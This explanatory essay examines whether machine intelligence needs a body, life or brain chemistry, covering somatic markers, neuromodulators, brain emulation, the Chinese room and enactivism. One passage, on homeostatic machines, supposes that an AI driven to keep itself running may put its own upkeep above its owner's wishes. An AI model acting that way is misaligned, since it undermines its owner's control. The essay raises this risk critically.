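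Defenders can reply that none of these people had lost every signal. A spinal injury spares the nerves of the face and the vagus nerve, which runs from the internal organs to the brain, and hormones still reach the brain through the blood. The patients might also have relied on the as-if loop, but scans of people with pure autonomic failure show shrinkage in some of the brain areas that the loop is supposed to use, which makes this less likely. Dunn and colleagues point out that the hypothesis is very hard to disprove because it is almost impossible to find someone who lacks both loops.

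The as-if loop also weakens any argument from the hypothesis to a general need for a body. If a simulated bodily reaction can guide a decision as well as a real one, a decision needs a stored rating of the option and a way to recall it. People may have acquired their ratings through real reactions, such as a racing heart, but the simulation doesn't need those reactions at the time of the choice.

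Conversely, a patient known as RMB, who had damage to part of the frontal lobe, had normal emotional reactions to pictures but played the gambling game badly. Emotional reactions are therefore not enough for good play. Bechara and colleagues themselves say that emotions sometimes mislead people, and that in certain tasks patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people.

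### What have later studies added?

Few studies have measured how much people sweat before a choice, the response that matters most here. Wright and Rakow report that a 2019 meta-analysis found only 20 such studies of the gambling task in people without a clinical condition. These showed a small to moderate link between stronger responses and better play. In two new studies of 36 people each, Wright and Rakow used a simpler game with two "money machines", one of which changed without warning from winning 70% of the time to winning 30%. People noticed and adjusted, though not completely. How much they sweated before a choice did not reliably predict whether they chose the better machine.

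Averages may hide what happens from card to card. People who sweat more throughout the game might play better simply because they are paying more attention. Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, therefore reanalysed the choices of 49 players by comparing each sweat response with that player's own average. A response one standard deviation above average was associated with 14% higher odds of choosing a risky deck, which would turn a 50% chance into about 53%. The link was clear only in roughly the first 30 cards. They consider this consistent with the hypothesis, since the body may react to risk before the player has learned to heed the reaction. But Damasio proposed that such warnings steer people away from bad choices, and these responses were not yet doing so.

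*Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a 2025 review, summarises the hypothesis as the view that emotion comes before explicit knowledge and contributes to it. On this view, emotion does not replace reasoning. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls rejects the hypothesis. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he argues that once the brain has worked out how rewarding something is, it would be inefficient to produce a bodily reaction, measure it and only then act.

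Part of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. In *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, the philosopher Giovanna Colombetti (2008) separates the general claim that people need bodily states to have preferences and make decisions from the specific claim that these states help by anticipating long-term results. The gambling task mainly tests the specific claim, for which the evidence is weak and mixed. The task also gives some evidence against the general claim, because the patients kept choosing cards without the anticipatory responses that were supposed to guide them.

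### Machines with something to lose

In 2019 Kingson Man and Damasio applied these ideas to machines. They proposed building ones that must keep themselves within safe limits, as living things do, and giving them something like feelings to show how well they are managing. Such a robot would treat a tear in its skin or a draining battery as bad for itself. Man and Damasio expected it to adapt better to changes in the world.

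Simulated agents had regulated internal states before. Ezequiel Di Paolo (2000) gave simulated robots a neural network that rewired itself when its activity left a set range. The robots learned to move towards light, and recovered the ability after their view of the world was inverted. A 2014 model by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin turns bodily need into a reward that a learning program can use. In its simplest form, the reward for an action is how much closer it brings an internal level *h* to its ideal value *h\**:

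$$r = |h^* - h_{\text{before}}| - |h^* - h_{\text{after}}|$$

Suppose a robot's ideal charge is 100 units, it has 60, and a visit to the charger adds 30. The reward is the reduction in the gap between its charge and the ideal, which is 40 − 10 = 30. A second visit takes the charge from 90 to 120, so the reward is 10 − 20 = −10. Whether the same action is good or bad therefore depends on how much power the robot needs.

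Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, objected that in earlier work the needs were only numbers with a biological label, and an agent's failures did not impair its own ability to think. They tried to build a system whose failures could impair it in this way. A small neural network had to recognise handwritten digits, and after every 100 or so images it could "ingest" the current digit or reject it. Ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raised the network's learning rate, which is how much it changes after each example, and ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered it. The network tested both choices by retraining a copy of itself on recent images, and took whichever gave better accuracy.

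The researchers then swapped the labels of two digits so that, for example, every 0 counted as a 9. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. With a swap about every 100 images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. It did this by raising its learning rate, though it was slow to lower the rate again when conditions became stable.

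This shows that a system can benefit from adjusting how fast it learns, but not that it benefits from being vulnerable. Man and colleagues compared their network with one whose learning rate was fixed and one whose rate varied at random, but not with standard methods that adjust the learning rate, or with a network that tried faster and slower learning in the same way but had no digits to "eat". In their outline of the program, the learning rate also changes according to the digit the network predicts, not the digit it is shown. A network that misclassified a 3 as an 8 would get the effect of an 8, so the mistake would not poison it. The tests used only two sets of simple images.

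### Is survival different from other goals?

Ma and Narayanan regard survival as one of many goals a designer can give a machine. Man and colleagues think survival is special. They argue that a reward in a game is arbitrary, whereas for their network "the object of the game is simply to keep playing the game".

Survival never ends, almost anything can threaten it, and failing at it means failing at everything else. An agent that has to survive in a changing world therefore gets broad and constant practice. But a long, varied task such as running a hospital's supplies could provide much of the same practice. A machine with such a task would also have a reason to keep itself working, because it could not deliver anything after breaking down. The need to survive would then follow from the goal, so the designer would not have to put it in first.

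Having something to lose doesn't guarantee good judgement either. EVR had a body that could go hungry, a family and savings, and he still made ruinous choices. Bacteria are always at risk of dying, but they haven't become generally intelligent.

The other objection is that a goal from a designer is not the machine's own. But Man and colleagues also chose the "needs" of their network, including which digits would help it. People didn't choose their needs either. Rolls estimates that human genes specify about 100 basic rewards and punishers, such as sweet tastes and pain, and people learn to value other things by associating them with these. If an inherited liking for sugar can be someone's own, it is not obvious why a goal from an engineer could never be a machine's own. Some philosophers answer that only a living thing maintains itself, but that is a claim about what minds are, not about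 how well a system without needs could choose.

Designers may leave out things they care about, as Neisser feared, and giving a machine bodily needs doesn't solve this practical problem. A machine that protects its battery has no more reason to respect its owner's wishes, and may have less. Man and Damasio recognised this danger and suggested giving such machines empathy as well.

### Valuing without feeling

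An agent that can't rank outcomes can only choose between them at random. General intelligence therefore needs a way of valuing outcomes that can cope with new situations and conflicting aims. A chess program values outcomes on a small scale when it scores each position and picks the move that leads to the best one. Claude Opus 5.5 did so over a wider range when it chose experiments in TasteVal, without a body to keep alive, and neither system has to feel anything to do this.

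Whether this counts as emotion depends on the definition. Rolls defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce, and that help an animal learn which actions to take. By that definition, a machine that learns from rewards might have something close to emotion. He treats conscious feeling as part of the separate, larger problem of consciousness. He also thinks people can reason their way to goals that override the rewards their genes specify, as when someone refuses cake for the sake of her health.

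Damage to the brain's valuing system often reduces people's feelings too, but this doesn't show that the two are inseparable, because one injury can affect both if they depend on the same area. Damasio's own hypothesis allows a somatic marker to steer a decision without the person being aware of it. If so, the felt emotion isn't necessary at that moment, which counts against the idea that valuing requires feeling.

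People might still need feelings to acquire values, even if they don't need them to use those values. Perhaps a marker can work unconsciously only because the original loss hurt. That may be true of people, though it would be hard to test, since nobody has found a person who grew up without any feelings. But the programs that taught themselves Go learned which positions were good from wins and losses alone, and hardly anyone thinks that losing hurt them.

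## How much does the brain's chemistry matter?

Hunger and fear change how people think partly through chemicals, such as hormones in the blood and dopamine in the brain. Digital computers have no such chemistry, and some critics of AI regard this as a basic difference. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) accepted that chemical processes are at least as important as electrical ones in the nervous system, but he did not think the material of a thinking machine mattered in principle.

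Turing's example was Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a general-purpose computer, which would have used wheels and cards instead of electricity. It would still have been a universal machine, so the main advantage of electricity is speed. Turing recommended looking for similarities between brains and computers in the mathematics of what they do.

He also considered the objection that the nervous system varies smoothly, while a digital computer jumps between separate states. He replied with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuously varying quantities. If it calculated π, its result would be slightly and unpredictably wrong. A digital computer could imitate it by choosing at random among values such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15, with suitable probabilities. This reply works for brains if tiny differences in, say, the concentration of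 a chemical have no important effect on thought, and only research on brains can show whether they do.

### One circuit, several rhythms

A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along a fibre. At most synapses, the junctions between neurons, a spike releases a chemical that excites or inhibits the next neuron within milliseconds. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, usually act more slowly and change how neurons respond to their other inputs.

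Some of the best evidence of what neuromodulators do comes from a crab's stomach. According to *Dopamine*, a review of how dopamine affects movement, a cluster of only 26 to 30 neurons controls both a fast rhythm that filters food and a slower one that chews it. Neuromodulators can change which neurons take part in which rhythm without changing the wiring. Dopamine, for example, alters the strength of synapses, the flow of charged particles into and out of cells, and where on the nerve fibre spikes begin.

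More than 30 substances affect this small circuit (*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*). In *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*, Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015) cut off the nerve inputs that supply many of these substances. Within 30 minutes, the fast rhythm had slowed and the neurons' relative timing had changed.

A wiring diagram therefore isn't enough to predict what a circuit will do. An accurate copy of the crab's circuit would have to include the effects of neuromodulators, though it could represent dopamine levels as a number that changes the strength of simulated synapses. Other systems can get similar flexibility without chemistry. A language model with fixed connections can translate a letter or correct a program, depending on what its user types.

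### Computing inside a single cell

The simplest artificial neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. It can't fire for either of two inputs alone but not fire when both arrive, because if each is enough to make it fire, the two together will be too. Engineers overcome this limit by combining several neurons in layers.

A real neuron may be able to do it alone. Most of its inputs arrive on branches called dendrites. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes electrical signals in some dendrites that are largest when the input is just strong enough to trigger them and smaller when the input is stronger. Two inputs together can therefore have less effect than one.

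David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured the complexity of a whole neuron in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They used a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and trained artificial neural networks to predict, to the millisecond, when the simulated neuron would fire. Matching it well required a network with five to eight layers.

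They also removed one type of molecule, the NMDA receptor, from the simulated neuron, and a network with a single hidden layer (one layer between input and output) could then match the neuron. An NMDA receptor lets charged particles into the cell only if a neurotransmitter has reached it and other inputs have already raised the voltage there. Inputs that arrive close together on a branch can therefore strengthen each other, which makes the neuron's response much harder to predict from their sum.

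*Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that the original networks performed almost as well with four layers as with seven, so the number of layers is not a fixed property of neurons. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, simulated human neurons were harder to match than simulated rat neurons. These studies show how difficult it is to reproduce everything a neuron does, but they don't show how much of that complexity the brain uses for reasoning.

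The 2021 study is evidence for both sides. It shows that one kind of molecule can greatly affect what a neuron computes. But the artificial network reproduced this effect without simulated receptors, just by learning which inputs lead to which outputs. The network matched a simulated neuron rather than a living one, and the simulated synapses did not learn, so the result doesn't show that the same method could capture everything a neuron does over a lifetime.

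It would also be an expensive way to copy a brain. The seven-layer network had about 9.2 million adjustable numbers. If each of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain needed a separate network of that size, the copy would need about

$$86 \times 10^{9} \times 9.2 \times 10^{6} \approx 8 \times 10^{17}$$

adjustable numbers. The true figure would probably be much lower, because most of the brain's neurons are smaller and simpler than the one in the study, and neurons of the same type could share a network.

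### Cells that help a fish give up

About half the cells in a human brain are not neurons. Most of these are glial cells, which supply neurons with energy, insulate their fibres and clear away used neurotransmitters. Some also help control behaviour. In 2019, Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues put young zebrafish in a virtual environment, then stopped the scenery from moving past them when they swam. After repeated failures, the fish stopped trying for a while.

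The researchers found that certain neurons signalled each failure to glial cells by releasing the neuromodulator noradrenaline. Calcium built up in the glial cells until they activated other neurons that suppressed swimming. When the researchers disabled the glial cells, the fish were much less likely to give up.

The glial cells had the same function as one of Simon's stopping rules, which is to abandon a method after it has failed too often. A simulated fish without glial cells might therefore swim uselessly for much longer than a real one. But a robot could follow the same rule by counting its failed attempts.

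### How detailed does a copy have to be?

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University asked what it would take to copy a brain in software. They listed eleven levels of detail, most of which add to the previous one.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Mental functions, as in traditional AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Brain regions and the links between them |
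| 3. Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Spikes of individual neurons and changes in synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each cell |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and activity of genes |
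| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins join together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those proteins are inside the cell |
| 10. Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Random movements and reactions of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

In an informal poll at a workshop for the report, most of the experts thought that a copy would need a level between 4 and 6. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, still call the required level a central unresolved question. They replace the single list with seven separate scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, neuromodulation and changes in synapses, because a model can be detailed in one respect and crude in another.

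Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain, by any method, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might simulate her writing well, but if asked about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of her brain would either remember the holiday or report that it couldn't.

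The invented holiday shows that the simulation is a poor copy of this woman, but it does not show that the simulation is unintelligent, because an intelligent stranger would not know about her holiday either.

### Worms and flies in software

The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but nobody has yet fully emulated the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that can crawl, but its body sent no information back to its nervous system. A later model, BAAIWorm (2024), added that feedback. It simulates 136 of the neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and its virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a complete digital twin.

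Chemistry is one of the main gaps in simulations of the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that carry signals, and that no simulation includes them. The omission probably matters. Some chemicals act outside synapses, so when researchers activated the worm's neurons and recorded how others responded, the signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring.

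Fruit flies have far more neurons, but simple models of their brains have done surprisingly well. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) describes a simulation of more than 125,000 neurons, roughly at level 4. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The model correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding.

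In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. According to the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the simulated brain sends only a few signals to the body, and separate software trained to imitate real flies turns them into steps. The company also says learning, hormones and states such as hunger are largely missing.

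Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model resembles a brain. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a worm's wiring to a fly's body. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's neural activity into leg movements, and the result walked much like a real fly. Worms have no legs, so their wiring could not contain instructions for walking, and all the learning had taken place in the artificial network.

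Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, avoided this problem by not training their model. They simulated 172,433 neurons from a fly's brain and nerve cord, using settings from the 2024 model, and put the virtual fly in nine walled arenas with 32 odour sources in total. It reached 95% of the sources. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number and type of each neuron's connections the same, it reached 18%.

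The wiring clearly affected the fly's behaviour, but it did not produce all of it. A rule the researchers wrote by hand compared the odour on the fly's two sides and calculated the turn. The simulated brain determined whether the fly turned towards or away from the odour, and how strongly.

The model's failures help to show which missing details matter. In a real fly, the neuron that triggers a fast escape jump connects to a leg muscle's motor neuron partly through an electrical junction. The wiring diagram lacks such junctions, and in the model the signal didn't get through. The signal got through once the researchers added a strong enough connection by hand.

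An error in the model's sense of smell made little difference to finding food, but it prevented the virtual fly from learning correctly from experience. Any odour activated about 68% of the cells that flies use for learning about odours, compared with 5% to 10% in real flies. The researchers trained the virtual fly by weakening certain synapses, as dopamine does after a real fly is punished. The fly learned to avoid an odour that came with punishment, but it also learned to avoid the odour when the punishment came without it. After the researchers reduced the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value, the fly learned to avoid the odour only when odour and punishment came together.

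### Could anything else do a neuron's job?

Defenders of multiple realizability sometimes imagine replacing a person's neurons, one at a time, with chips that respond to signals in the same way. If the person's thoughts and behaviour stay the same, neurons can't be essential to either. But whether such chips are possible depends on everything a neuron does.

The philosopher Rosa Cao argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that neurons do so much that few other materials could do their job. For example, some neurons signal with nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes and can affect nearby cells without a synapse. Neurons also grow new connections and withdraw old ones. A replacement that did all this might be very like a neuron. On this view, functionalists can still define mental states by what they do, but they have less reason to expect that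 silicon could have the same ones.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes coarse from fine similarities in function. A computer might go through steps that correspond to the firing of each neuron. But neurons also affect one another through electric fields and take part in rhythms that spread across the brain, and the computer's parts need not interact in those ways. He is mainly concerned with conscious experience, which he links to the activity of living cells, rather than with how well the computer would solve problems.

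Functionalists can reply that a replacement needs to reproduce only the details that affect what the whole system does. Research on the crab's stomach gives this some support. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of the circuit behind the fast rhythm, with different cell properties and synapse strengths. More than 400,000 versions produced a rhythm like a real animal's, and some of these had very different settings. Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet worms behave in broadly similar ways.

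This evidence shows that a nervous system can work with different amounts of the same ingredients, but not that it can do without one of them. Prinz and her colleagues varied the number of ion channels, for instance, but every working circuit had some. In the fly model, leaving out the electrical junction stopped the escape signal completely.

Intelligence may not require the same parts as a human brain, or even the same mental states. A quartz crystal can't replace the pendulum in a pendulum clock, but a quartz clock keeps better time because its other parts suit the crystal. Similarly, a machine with a different design from the brain could learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, even if Cao is right that silicon can't replace a neuron in a human brain or have exactly the mental states that people have.

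### Are brains too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that human-level machine intelligence is mathematically impossible. They claim the only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and mind in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts how both behave. But the brain is a complex system whose behaviour depends on its whole history, not just its last few states, and they say no mathematics can predict such systems accurately enough.

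*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible* (Rapaport, 2023) replies that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that the task is beyond current methods. A proof of impossibility would have to cover methods that nobody has invented yet. Mathematicians have such proofs for some problems, but Landgrebe and Smith offer none for this one. Instead they cite leading physicists who doubted that the necessary mathematics would ever exist.

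He also questions whether the model must be perfect. People act on incomplete knowledge, misunderstand puns and crash cars, but we still consider them intelligent. Waymo's record suggests that a self-driving car can be safer than a human driver without predicting traffic perfectly.

Landgrebe and Smith say that even an approximate model must fail, because its results will move exponentially further from reality. This is a problem for forecasting. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in a particular town in six weeks, because tiny errors in today's measurements grow too large. But the same model can simulate realistic rain. In the same way, a copy of a woman's brain might soon be thinking about lunch while she was thinking about work. The copy would fail to predict her thoughts, but it might think just as well as she does.

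Landgrebe and Smith's claim that emulation is the only way to build human-level intelligence is even harder to defend. Rapaport compares it to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He says AI researchers are trying to find out how much of thinking a computer can do, and copying a brain is only one possible method. Landgrebe and Smith reject the alternatives partly because they think language is too complex for any model. They say nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Language models built without emulating a brain have since learned to hold long conversations on almost any subject.

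Landgrebe and Smith also use turbulence, the irregular swirling of fluids, as an example of a complex system that mathematics cannot predict. Turbulence is still very hard to predict in detail, but the AI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did so without a model of a human brain or a perfect model of a fluid.

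## Must a thinking thing be alive?

The AI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did not copy a brain, and many philosophers would say they did not understand their own proof. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) gave the best-known argument for this view. He held that running a program is never enough for understanding, and that understanding depends on what brains physically do. Others argue that only living things can have minds, because only something that has to maintain itself has concerns of its own.

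### The Chinese room

Searle aimed his argument at a program by Roger Schank of Yale University that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man had eaten the hamburger, a program of this kind could answer no, although the story never says so. It relied on a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers said that such a program literally understood the story.

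Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. They are a restaurant outline, a story and some questions, but he doesn't know that. He follows an English rule book to match characters by shape and choose which ones to send out in reply. With practice, his answers come to look like a native speaker's. He has everything a computer running the same program would have, yet he doesn't understand a word of the story. Searle concluded that the computer doesn't either. In his terms, a program has syntax (rules for arranging symbols) but no semantics (meaning).

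According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system, including the rule book and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He also rejected the idea that a second system inside him would understand it, because that system would know only which squiggle follows which. By the same reasoning, he argued, his stomach would understand things too, since people can also describe digestion as information processing.

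This answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in him can. But if we ask him in English what happened to the hamburger, he has no idea, while the same question in Chinese gets a correct answer. The two sets of answers are so separate that something in him may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. A stomach is different because it can't hold a conversation.

The scale of the task also makes intuition a poor guide. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers and uses nearly all of them to produce each word or part of a word. A man doing one multiplication a second would need more than 5,000 years to produce each one. Even if speed is irrelevant, as Searle could argue, hardly anyone has a clear sense of what such a system would or wouldn't understand.

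The robot reply proposes giving the computer a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have some connection with the world. Harnad's proposal for grounding is of this kind. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. The Chinese room therefore doesn't support the view that a body would supply what a chatbot lacks. But Searle's answer has the same weakness as before, because the robot could have a connection with hamburgers that the man inside it doesn't.

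Searle denied that even a program that copied every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain would understand Chinese. He pictured a man turning valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The pipes would reproduce the pattern of firing but lack what he called the brain's "causal powers", meaning whatever brains physically do to produce understanding.

Searle didn't think that only neurons could have the powers needed for thought. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded people as machines, and he allowed that Martians with brains made of something else might think too. He considered this a matter for experiment, like whether a chemical other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. Biologists can test for photosynthesis by measuring what a plant takes in and gives off, but Searle didn't identify the brain's crucial powers, so nobody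 can check whether a machine has them.

Searle's argument is about understanding, not about intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it. He stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the room does as well as a person on any test of its answers. The argument isn't directly about consciousness either, because the man in the room is conscious and still doesn't understand Chinese. The missing property is intentionality, which means being about something, as a thought about a hamburger is. If Searle is right, a machine could do excellent physics without meaning anything by its equations.

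### From staying alive to having a mind

Enactivists say more specifically that programs lack living things' ability to produce themselves. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production, for the way a system continually produces its own parts and maintains a boundary around them. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) contrasts living cells with a car factory, which turns raw materials into cars but doesn't produce itself.

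A bacterium swimming towards sugar is a simple example. It breaks sugar down for energy and materials, which it uses to rebuild its enzymes and membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes together, and the enzymes help to make more membrane. The bacterium swims in short, fairly straight runs, and between runs it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. When the sugar concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so on average it moves towards the source. If it goes without food for long enough, the cycle stops and the cell falls apart.

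Maturana and Varela held that living in this way is already a form of cognition. The philosopher Evan Thompson develops the idea in *Mind in Life* (2007). Sugar is food only for something that can use it, so its chemistry alone doesn't make it food. By keeping itself going, the bacterium makes some things in its surroundings good for it and others bad, and it behaves accordingly. Enactivists call this sense-making and regard it as the simplest kind of mind. On this view, a woman's worry about her mortgage is a very elaborate form of sense-making.

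Ezequiel Di Paolo found a gap in this argument in 2005. A system either produces itself or it doesn't, so self-production explains why death is bad for a bacterium but not why being hungry is worse than being well fed. He therefore added adaptivity, the ability to detect a drift towards danger and correct it in time. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman similarly say in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that things begin to matter to an organism once it can regulate its exchanges with its surroundings.

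Even with this addition, the argument is that every living thing has a mind of some sort. That wouldn't mean that only living things have minds. To establish that, enactivists also need to show that only self-production can make things matter to a system.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) defends a claim of this kind by contrasting embryos with machine learning. An embryo builds its own body, whereas training adjusts numbers on unchanging hardware to reduce an error that comes from outside. A data centre uses energy, but its hardware does not depend on the algorithm's survival. Bruiger argues that an autopoietic (self-producing) system's surroundings matter to it because it depends on them. He thinks a fully autonomous machine would need the same dependence, which may be impossible or unwise to create.

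These arguments concern whether a system's goals are its own. Roli and colleagues add a more easily tested claim about what a system can do.

### Uses that nobody could list

Roli and colleagues argue that nobody could list all the uses of an object in advance, because new goals and situations keep creating more. Someone with a leaking ceiling might plug the hole with a cork wrapped in a wax-soaked rag and hold it there with duct tape. An engine block can serve as a paperweight or the chassis of a tractor, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another. Someone who knows only that an engine block can hold down paper can't infer that its corners are sharp enough to crack a coconut.

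Roli and colleagues say that a program starts with a fixed set of categories and can only deduce what follows from them. It could work out how to crack a coconut with an engine block if someone had told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They compare the program's possibilities to the huge number of ways Lego bricks fit together. A person with a cutter and sticky tape can also join the bricks in ways their design never allowed for. They think organisms can improvise like this because organisms want things, and they conclude that no ordinary computer program, even in a robot, can have full general intelligence.

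It's plausible that nobody could list every use for an engine block, but a program doesn't need such a list. A dictionary doesn't list every sentence, yet we can describe a new use for an engine block with the words in it. Language models learn their categories from examples and can combine them in new ways. Roli and colleagues would call this mere recombination. But a person who cracks a coconut with an engine block is also combining familiar things, so dismissing recombination would mean dismissing a lot of human ingenuity.

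A program can also test guesses in the physical world and so discover things its programmers never put into it. Seth describes how, in the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used a program modelled on natural selection to design circuits on reconfigurable chips. Some of the successful circuits relied on the position of their components relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, which Thompson tried to overcome by running the process in fridges set to different temperatures. The program had found uses for physical properties that nobody had designed into the circuits, although it did so blindly and Thompson had chosen the goal.

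Roli and colleagues say that organisms act partly from their own history, while a program's inputs entirely determine its outputs. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that language models have a history too, in the numbers they learned during training and the text of the current session. But an organism builds the body that stores its history, whereas engineers build the model's hardware.

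Current AI agents can improvise less blindly than Thompson's program. GPT-6 Astra, for example, used the camera on its other arm to find the opening of the vase. It may have learned this trick from text, though people also learn many of their tricks from others.

Mathematics is a clearer test. Roli and colleagues argued that mathematical discovery depends on insights that no algorithm can supply. As evidence, they cited Andrew Wiles, who described his work on Fermat's last theorem as stumbling around dark rooms until he found the light switch. AI systems running on digital computers have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so if those solutions needed insight, algorithms can supply it.

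Other results fit Roli and colleagues' view better. For example, the agents in Epoch AI's test fell far short of the human training method. People also set the goals in all these cases, so the results don't refute the narrower claim that programs can't set their own. Jaeger bases that claim on self-production in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he discusses judging which problems are relevant as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. Researchers could test this claim by leaving agents in a rich environment for months, without instructions, and seeing whether they keep starting new kinds of project or settle into a few routines.

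### Seth's case that consciousness needs life

Seth's main claim is about consciousness, not problem solving. He uses Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and treats consciousness as separate from it. In his version of biological naturalism, only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't insist that life must be based on carbon, and he says he may be wrong.

Seth thinks people expect cleverer machines to become conscious because they regard both intelligence and consciousness as special human qualities. A conventional computer could be conscious only if the right computation were enough for consciousness, which Seth doubts. The same software can run on different computers, but brains have no such clear division between software and hardware. For example, some of a neuron's spikes may protect it from harmful by-products of its own metabolism, so its signalling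 may also help keep it alive.

The positive part of Seth's argument begins with predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by guessing what causes its sensory signals and correcting the guess when its predictions fail. Seth thinks these best guesses make up what we consciously experience. Many of them concern the body, and their main purpose is to control it. If the brain predicts a body temperature of 37°C and the signals indicate 36°C, it can make the body shiver until the signals match the prediction. Seth suggests that emotions and moods come from this kind of regulation, which would explain why they feel good or bad.

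To extend the argument to single cells, Seth uses the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. A living thing can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so it has to avoid signals that would be very surprising for a creature of its kind. It can't measure this surprise directly, but it can reduce a related quantity called free energy:

$$F = -\ln p(o) + D$$

Here *p(o)* is the probability of the signals *o* under the organism's model of the world, and −ln *p(o)* is the surprise. A signal with a 50% probability has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a 1% probability has a surprise of about 4.6. *D* measures how far the organism's guess about the cause of the signals is from the best guess its model allows. *D* is never negative, so surprise can't be greater than *F*, and an organism that keeps *F* low also keeps its surprise low.

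Metabolism reduces a different quantity that physicists also call free energy. Seth suggests that the two kinds of reduction may be the same thing in some physical sense. If so, perception and experience would be continuous with the way a cell keeps itself alive. He acknowledges that researchers still dispute this connection.

### What the commentators said

In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, a reply to Seth in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes Seth's biological approach but doubts that action serves prediction. A male funnel-web spider can live for decades in his den, where little surprises him, but to mate he has to go out and face many dangers. Males that always avoided surprise would leave no offspring. Corals release eggs and sperm into the sea and never find out whether the timing was good, so good timing can't make their later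 sensations more predictable. The spider is also an awkward case for enactivists, because he risks his own survival to reproduce, which matters more in evolution.

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that many of the properties Seth discusses may be unique to living things only for now. Engineers already use predictive processing in AI, build chips that work with continuous signals, and put AI in robots. Kleiner thinks this leaves biological naturalists with a dilemma. If they base consciousness on one of these properties, a machine may soon have it. If they keep switching to whatever machines still lack, they are only naming the current differences between machines and living things.

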